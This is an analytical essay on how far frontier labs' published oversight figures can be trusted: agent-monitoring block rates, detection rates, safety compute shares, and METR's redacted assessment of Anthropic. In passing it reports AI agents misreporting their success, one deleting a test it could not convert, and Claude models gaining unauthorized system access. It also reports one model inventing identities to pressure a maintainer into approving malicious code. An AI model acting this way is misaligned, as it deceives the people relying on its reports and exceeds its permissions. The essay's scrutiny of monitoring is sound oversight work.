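| Agents active at once on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 |
| Coverage | 100% |
| Agents' decisions during the month | Over 1 billion |
| Decisions blocked in advance | About 1 in 47,000 (0.002%) |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week |
| Transcripts sent to people | About 50 a week |

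One in 47,000 of the month's billion decisions was blocked, which comes to over 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. Only one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flagged reached a person.

People couldn't check everything at this scale. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours to check, a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people. So Anthropic has to rely on automatic checks for nearly all of its oversight, which depends on those checks picking the right 50 transcripts for people to read.

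The published numbers don't show what share of the serious transcripts people see. If 1% of the flagged transcripts, or 1,000 a week, contained something serious, people reading 50 a week would see at most one in 20 of those. If only ten were serious and the system ranked them at the top, people would see them all.

Anthropic could learn more by having people also read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that the system ranks lower. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were serious. There could still be nearly 1,000 serious cases a week. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing serious would reduce that upper limit to about 100.

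The escalation rate also depends on how many reviewers are available. If the number of agents doubled and the system flagged 200,000 transcripts a week, but people still reviewed only 50, one in 4,000 flagged transcripts would reach a person. The rate would halve even if the agents behaved no better.

### Why few blocks can be good or bad news

The number of blocks depends on how often agents try something dangerous and how well the monitor recognizes it. It also includes mistakes, where the monitor stops something harmless:

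blocks = (dangerous actions × share caught) + (harmless actions × share wrongly blocked)

Anthropic published the total on the left. The total does put a limit on the mistakes, because wrongly blocked actions can't outnumber all blocked actions. The monitor therefore interrupts harmless work very rarely, at most about once in 47,000 decisions. But many combinations of agent behavior and monitor quality would produce the same total. The following table assumes a billion decisions and, for simplicity, that every block was correct:

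| Share of dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions in the month | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 21,500 | About 200 |
| 90% | About 23,600 | About 2,400 |
| 50% | About 42,600 | About 21,300 |
| 10% | About 212,800 | About 191,500 |

A lab in the first row has well-behaved agents and an excellent monitor, while a lab in the last row has a serious problem it mostly can't see, yet both would report one block in 47,000 decisions. A change in the rate would be just as ambiguous, since a halving by next August could mean either that the agents had improved or that the monitor had become worse at recognizing trouble.

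To tell these apart, readers need the detection rate, which is the share of known misbehavior that the monitor catches. Researchers can estimate it by giving the monitor examples they already know to be bad and counting how many it flags. According to Park, outside verification of the oversight figures would require published detection rates and independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for failures. Red-teaming is important because a lab's own tests cover only the failures its staff have thought of.

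Anthropic has published similar figures for a different monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after responding, to find people misusing the model. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations flagged as potentially harmful by a stronger classifier (a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless), and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is not a share of all harmful conversations, because a harmful conversation that both systems overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

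The 78% figure doesn't apply to the monitor on Anthropic's internal agents, which does a different job. A false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 10 million false alarms in a billion decisions, and the internal system blocks far fewer actions than that. A monitor might block so few because it is very accurate or because it steps in only when the danger is obvious, and the second kind would miss more. But the October figures show that Anthropic can measure a monitor's detection rate and is willing to publish one, so it could reasonably do the same for the monitor on its internal agents.

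The 0.002% figure is also not the rate at which agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that an agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

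The 2% figure counts sessions, while Anthropic's block rate counts decisions. If a typical session had 200 decisions and a false report counted as one, false reports in 2% of sessions would amount to one decision in 10,000, nearly five times Anthropic's block rate. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's monitor misses four out of five problems, because the agents and users were different, and a system that stops dangerous actions may have no reason to block an overly positive report. An agent that misreports its results can still do real damage in AI research, where people choose the next experiment based on the last one.

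### What one platform leaves out

A coverage figure depends on which agents a lab counts. The 30,000 agents were only those on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that platform handled 90% of agents' work and the rest went unmonitored, coverage would be 100% on the platform but 90% across the company.

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July, acknowledged that monitoring didn't reach all of the company's use of agents. Either coverage improved within weeks, or the 100% figure applies to a narrower set of agents than the risk report did. Anthropic should explain which it was, because better coverage would be a real achievement, while a narrower set would mostly be a difference in definitions.

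Some of the worst incidents have happened away from Anthropic's own systems, so even a perfect record on its main platform would not reflect them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and they reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

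A lab can also be wrong about whether a safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters are separate from the monitors on internal agents, but a lab could make the same mistake with either. Because filters that aren't running block nothing, a report that counted only blocks would have made those eleven months look unusually safe. A coverage figure would have exposed the problem only if Anthropic had included the contractors' chats in the total.

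It would therefore help if Anthropic published monitoring coverage for all its internal use and named the kinds of use that its monitors don't reach, with a rough estimate of how much work each involves. It could do this without explaining how the monitors operate. If it also listed recent incidents, including those in outside test environments, readers could better judge whether the monitoring covers the right places.

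### One week of compute

Anthropic's third measurement covered its use of compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research. Within AI-driven AI R&D, where AI does the research work, the safety share was about 12%. Both figures exclude the compute Anthropic uses to serve its customers.

The two percentages also mean that AI-driven work used at most about half of all R&D compute, allowing for rounding. If it had used more, the 12% of its compute that went to safety would have exceeded the 6% of all R&D compute that did. The safety share in the rest of R&D must also have been below 6%. If AI-driven work used 20% of R&D compute, for example, the safety share elsewhere was about 4.5%, and if it used 40%, about 2%.

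One plausible reason for the difference is that safety researchers use agents heavily but seldom need the huge training runs that dominate the rest of R&D. A reader who sees only the 12% figure might think Anthropic devotes that share of its research compute to safety, when the overall share is half that.

### What counts as safety research?

A lot of AI research improves both safety and capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful and less likely to do something its user didn't want. According to IT之家, Anthropic left such mixed work out of the safety share, which is one reason it calls the 6% figure conservative.

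The treatment of mixed work could change the reported figure a lot. A lab that used 6% of its research compute for safety alone and 10% for mixed work could report 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it counted half of the mixed work, or 16% if it counted all of it. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the rule that gives the lowest figure, since a company that wanted to look good would have counted the mixed work. The size of the mixed category would still be worth publishing, because without it readers can't tell how much the strict rule lowers the figure.

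Anthropic's other reason is that the figure leaves out the compute used for safety classifiers. Including it would raise the share by less than a reader might expect. If the classifiers used 4 units of compute on top of every 100 that went to R&D, the combined safety share would be 10 out of 104, or 9.6%. The combined figure would also measure something different, since running a filter protects people from today's models but doesn't necessarily teach researchers how to make the next one safe.

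Even if the definition is conservative, the sorting could still contain errors. Park says that to verify the compute figures, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions with them, and someone would have to rerun the work-sorting classifier on a random sample of the data. A second run would show whether the classifier gives consistent answers, but it wouldn't catch a mistake the classifier makes every time, such as treating tests of a model's coding ability as safety research. An outsider should therefore also sort some of the sample by hand.

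That work would need access to internal records, and evaluators may not be free to publish everything they find in them, as METR's November assessment showed.

### Why one week isn't enough

A lab's use of compute can change a lot from week to week because large training runs start and stop. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week. If all research uses 60 units one week, their share is 10%. If a large run raises the total to 120 the next week, their share falls to 5%, even though they are doing the same work.

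Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the week in July was quiet, busy or typical. That week also came two months before Amodei's call for pacing, so it can't show whether Anthropic has acted on that call. An average over three months would be much more informative. If Anthropic prefers to publish single weeks, it could have an outsider pick them at random afterwards, so that its staff couldn't prepare for the measurement.

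Even a steady rise in safety's share of research compute wouldn't always mean more safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a version of pacing in which labs, once automated research crosses a risk threshold, shift compute and talent either to making AI research safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI through new applications. A lab might use 100 units of compute for research, 6 of them for safety. If it moved 30 units from ordinary research to serving customers, safety would have 6 of the remaining 70 units, or 8.6%. The lab would have slowed its capability research, which may be worth doing, but its safety researchers would have no more compute than before. An index of changes in total research compute would let readers tell whether the share rose because safety got more compute or because total research compute fell, without revealing the amounts.

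### Does the 6% reveal Anthropic's priorities?

Excluding mixed work, Anthropic used almost 16 times as much research compute on other things as on safety. That ratio is striking for a company that says AI could be catastrophic, but it is weak evidence of neglect, because research takes more than compute and safety research often needs less of it. Anthropic's June experiment on weaker models supervising stronger ones, for example, used only about $18,000 of compute. Reading transcripts and designing tests take skilled people and comparatively little computing power.

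Low compute needs don't fully justify a low share, though. Finding out why the June result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models may require experiments at that size, which use much more compute. The 6% share is too little if safety researchers often have to wait for compute, but giving them more wouldn't achieve much if they can already run every experiment they think worthwhile. Anthropic could ask them, and their answer would be better evidence of its priorities than the percentage is.

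Staff time is another useful comparison. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers allocate their time, as well as how a company divides its research spending between labor and capital such as chips. If a third of Anthropic's researchers worked on safety with 6% of the compute, the company would look quite different from one where 6% of the researchers did. (The one-third is hypothetical.)

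Anyone who thought that safety research took up a large part of Anthropic's computing power should revise that view in light of the 6% figure. It shouldn't much affect the view of someone who already thought Anthropic mainly builds more capable models and also does safety research, because both a serious safety effort and a modest one could produce this figure. Changes in the share as Anthropic's compute grows will be more revealing. If research compute doubled while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would have a third more compute, but everyone else's would have slightly more than doubled. Whether that was acceptable would depend on whether safety work was keeping up with the models.

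## Can outsiders check what a lab reports?

METR's November assessment at Anthropic was meant to include a check of how the company splits its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reason may be innocent, such as a shortage of time. But without the check, the assessment can't confirm the 6% safety share, although Anthropic had called compute one of the easiest things to verify.

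METR nevertheless got extensive access to the company, and its work there is the best evidence so far of how much an outsider can establish about a frontier lab.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, so the effort came to a little over half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys and the use of AI. They also had benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR called the access "unprecedented". The access included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

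Brinsa explains that METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This simple record was one of the most useful because it put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones, so METR could follow progress without waiting for launches.

METR's access was limited because Anthropic could turn down individual requests and METR could not look through the company's systems freely. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on the scores Anthropic supplied. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In a future assessment, METR could catch mistakes with fairly little effort by rerunning a few of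 the lab's benchmarks itself.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, which would make a year's progress equal to about 16 months or three years of progress at the earlier pace.

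The public part of the evidence is mostly an analysis of benchmark scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score described earlier, and METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed it before and after October 2025. The result depends a good deal on how one does the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |
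| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the benchmarks. To turn test results into a measure of ability, METR had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. A model that goes from solving 90% of a benchmark to solving 95% has improved a little if the extra tasks were only slightly harder than the ones before, and a lot if they were far harder. This question comes up more often now that Anthropic's models solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks. When METR changed the assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

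METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores the misleading ones. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so any later period would look fast by comparison.

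From the benchmark scores alone, a reader can therefore conclude that Anthropic has probably sped up, but can't be confident that its pace has doubled. A speedup factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any change. METR's estimate of about two rests partly on evidence that the public can't see. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. He may be right, but the redacted evidence doesn't settle the matter, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it.

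Two things make METR's judgment more credible. Scores from unreleased models point to a lasting change in the trend rather than a single jump. And according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

The assessment also gives reason to put little weight on a much larger estimate. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times in October, as Cotra mentioned, but that average came from informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if every answer was accurate, an employee who sets up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for it to run.

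### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps about 80%, but presented this as a subjective guess. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes the company roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true speed-up is only 1.4, the same share gives a factor of about 1.3.

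METR could confidently rule out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. Others were harder to exclude. METR thought that factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, which made some experiments impractical, and that staff now tried far more of them with AI's help. That account fits the AI explanation better. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, so the 80% figure could be quite wrong even though METR had good access.

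According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting this could come soon. This agrees only loosely with Anthropic's September figures, in which no work was at the fully autonomous level, because METR's published estimate concerns the company's speed and doesn't test the 26%.

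METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment about this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. A bottleneck could still appear later, for example if AI came up with ideas faster than the company's chips could test them. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that no bottleneck will appear, and outsiders can't inspect the best evidence on whether one will.

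### What did Anthropic remove?

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. So Anthropic couldn't make METR soften "about twice" to "somewhat faster", but it could limit what readers learned about METR's reasons for the estimate.

Anthropic used this power on more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists, in general terms, what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

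Despite the redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, its analysis of benchmark scores, its guess about AI's share, and its reasons for thinking its estimate of the speed-up might be too high or too low. It also described, in the table or in the text, every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, made this argument in a post on X that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

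This is a strong reason not to publish evidence as detailed as METR's. A competitor would use an estimate of how much each kind of method had contributed to progress to decide where to put its researchers. With a list of bottlenecks, it wouldn't have to find them by trial and error, and with a forecast for the next model, it would know how fast it had to move to keep up. This could do harm even if no competitor had bad intentions, since a lab that shared all of Amodei's worries would still use what it learned. Anthropic wants the whole frontier to slow down, so publishing a guide to faster AI research would defeat its own purpose, and it couldn't take the information back.

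Even giving such information to an evaluator has risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an obvious target, so a lab has a legitimate reason to be careful about what it shares.

The argument doesn't show that every redaction was necessary, though. The same fact can be dangerous to publish, valuable to a competitor and embarrassing to the company, and Anthropic alone decided which facts to remove. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with that concern may criticize redactions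 more gently than one with a legal right of access.

This is awkward for Anthropic, which wrote in September that "we" should do everything possible to close the gap between what the labs know and what the public knows. Anthropic does deserve credit for letting METR publish its conclusion that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That conclusion is probably more useful for thinking about pacing than any of the three September measurements, and Anthropic could have kept METR out altogether. But a citizen deciding whether to slow AI down received a number somewhere between 1.3 and 3, on the word of a few people. Anthropic's conduct falls short of "everything possible", though it fits the more modest principle that independent experts should see whatever is too risky to publish.

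There are ways to narrow the gap without giving competitors a guide. Anthropic and METR could let someone they both trust rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic could also release the evidence after a year or so, when competitors would gain less from it, although the public might have needed it sooner. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the full evidence to people who can act on it.

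### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own reasoning

METR has also checked Anthropic's arguments about risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

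Many of the problems were in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. It criticized Anthropic's framing of the questions, the coarse answer options and the small sample. If a company asks 20 people whether a model can do something and all of them answer no, as many as 14% of a large staff might still answer yes. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This small error made the result look more reassuring than it was, and people who read only the report could not have noticed it.

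The report concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before then, which could also contribute to the danger. Six months later, METR found something very like this at Anthropic.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence, but by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. A company's poor argument is worth catching early even when its conclusion is right, because the same argument may fail for the next model.

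The review also had some effect. METR produced a second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR still recommends its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. This is good practice because a lab could otherwise correct its mistakes before publication and leave no public trace of them. One weakness of the updated review is that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. The report relied substantially on that evidence, which included internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

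Alongside its assessment on 5 November, METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report. In it, METR judged that the risk of catastrophe was low and that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold should come well before the danger.

The August case was partly about wording. Anthropic stated more firmly in its public report than in the private version that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Brinsa adds that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate, but because its own safety policy treats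 a doubling as dramatic acceleration, the public report left readers with the wrong impression, which only someone with both versions could have caught.

The review came 113 days after the date it covered, which is almost exactly how long METR's time horizons take to double. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold, Anthropic probably had considerably better ones. Careful work makes some delay unavoidable, but a warning is much less useful when it describes the previous generation of models.

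Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. Such a request would at least come from someone other than the executives whose work is under review.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

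On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the continuing access Amodei promised in September. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. METR's eleven-week assessment was nearly over by then, so its redactions don't prove that the embedded team's findings will also be redacted.

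Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that the independent evaluators at Anthropic can publish their conclusions about Claude's safety without a veto from the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are correct, and both apply to METR's assessment. A reader who has seen only a headline saying that the company can't silence the evaluators will expect fuller disclosure than these terms guarantee.

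In its October update, Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that the evaluators' job is to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks of building Anthropic's models. Evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit specializing in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. At the time of the update, it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Anthropic connected the program to Amodei's promise and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

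A day before Anthropic published its measurements, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

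The November assessment gives this complaint some support. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which is about the best it could do. But few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and the labs want to hire them too, so conflicts like this will keep arising. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. The embedded team now also relies on Anthropic for its equipment and offices. None of this is improper, but Anthropic's own criteria warn against this kind of operational dependence.

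Gyges is less persuasive about staff. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can grow. But six people still can't follow 30,000 agents, so they will have to work from samples and choose carefully where to look, as auditors do in any large company.

METR has shown that a very small team can find real problems. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 100% coverage figure doesn't mean much without this kind of test, because an agent could exploit a flaw in a monitor that covers everything. The March test covered only some of the systems and took place five months before the period the coverage figure describes, so someone should repeat it.

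The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR did catch a miscounted survey answer and a misleading sentence about the factor of two, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that it is no meaningful check at all. METR can make public errors damaging for Anthropic, but it can't do much if Anthropic decides to accept the damage.

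More evaluators would help with part of the problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's estimate can't currently be repeated because no one else can examine the evidence behind it. Anthropic could show the same material to a second group unconnected to METR and ask it for its own estimate. If both estimates were near two, readers would have much better reason to believe the figure, and Anthropic wouldn't have to publish any secrets.

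### The dispute over British testing

While Anthropic was opening its offices to METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute was having more trouble. The institute tests frontier models before release, and its tests can reveal things that a lab's figures about its own agents would not show. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Anthropic's account, that in one such test Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

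In early September, Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI.

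On 25 September, the White House said it wanted the US to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Its reason was "Because they're American companies". The same day, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Anthropic's refusal to submit a model as its second within a month.

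If Anthropic was following the government's wishes, the episode is weaker evidence that the company wanted to avoid scrutiny. The White House's position may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but this is a guess, and reports of that position appeared 16 days after the news about the model. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing. On 22 September, METR published a summary of tests it had run on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

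Unlike METR, the institute answers to an elected government, which can use the institute's findings to protect the country's networks or write laws. METR is a nonprofit and can only publish and advise. A lab that admits evaluators it has chosen but leaves out a public body still controls who checks its reports.

The gap in British access seems to have been short. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would keep its pre-release access to frontier models. But in the meantime at least one Anthropic model had reached customers without the institute testing it, and a White House request had been enough to put the arrangement in doubt.

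## Can figures from different labs be compared?

A pacing agreement would cover several labs, so someone would have to compare their figures. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own research eleven days apart in September 2026, and the two accounts have almost no metrics in common.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for an AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

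Much of OpenAI's account describes how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organization, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had worked less in total than people.

At OpenAI, agents therefore did 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%. This figure counts how long agents run, while Anthropic's 26% depends on who led the task, however long it took. If a researcher at OpenAI has four agents spend two hours each on the same problem and uses only one of the answers, that still counts as a full agent-workday. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI had automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic.

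OpenAI also measured how often people had to step in, which is closer to what Anthropic measured. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. (Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that took *agents* four to eight hours, but the hours are estimates of human time.)

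Even OpenAI's figure can't be converted into a share of work that AI leads. On Epoch AI's scale, a person may correct the AI during a task that the AI leads. Suppose agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, 35 of them with help. If people only made small corrections, AI may have led all 60. If people decided what to do next in all 35, AI led at most 25, and fewer if some researchers had worked out the whole plan before writing their request. The figure also leaves out work that nobody gave to an agent and tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and people probably do a larger share of both.

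Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using the list, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. This seems to fit Anthropic's view that Claude was still weak at choosing goals, but the fraction would be small even if agents did a good deal of planning. OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes far fewer tokens to write down than a program does.

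OpenAI's figures on compute are more useful for thinking about a slowdown. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute that Astra-class models received for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the fall. It follows that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of this compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute will naturally move to other research when new controls restrict one use of it. Anthropic's 6% safety share can't show such a shift, because it covers one week and divides compute by purpose rather than by model.

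### What have other developers disclosed?

Google's and Anthropic's figures for AI-written code are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure for May was over 80% of merged code. Google also writes code for its search engine, maps and many other products, so its figure is weak evidence about AI research at Google DeepMind. The two companies may also differ in how they separate code that AI wrote from code that a person wrote with AI's help.

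A lab may be automating its work with a competitor's AI. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models as part of a deal over compute. This is a guess, but if it is true, a high automation share at Google would partly reflect how good Claude is. A lab's figures should therefore separate work done by its own models from work done by a competitor's.

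Google DeepMind and xAI both published safety frameworks in 2025, but these set rules for handling dangerous capabilities and don't show how fast research is going. Meta and Google let METR test internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, but the results were METR's findings rather than figures the companies had committed to publish. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have played little part in the exchange of figures between OpenAI and Anthropic. They may still have disclosed some, since a company can mention a number in an earnings call or a technical report without anyone in the debate noticing.

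Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and measure them. This gives outsiders better evidence about the finished models than OpenAI or Anthropic usually provides, though it doesn't show how much of the research was done by AI.

### Pretraining loss

The nearest thing to a shared measure is pretraining loss. A language model divides text into tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words, and a researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

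loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 10% it is 2.30, and at 90% it is 0.11. The average loss over a large amount of text the model hasn't trained on is its pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

Pachocki published this number for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from training a very good predictor of data, and that other methods mainly use what the predictor has learned. He therefore thought the best way to follow progress was to follow the predictor. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

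According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. By the formula above, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 raised the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%.

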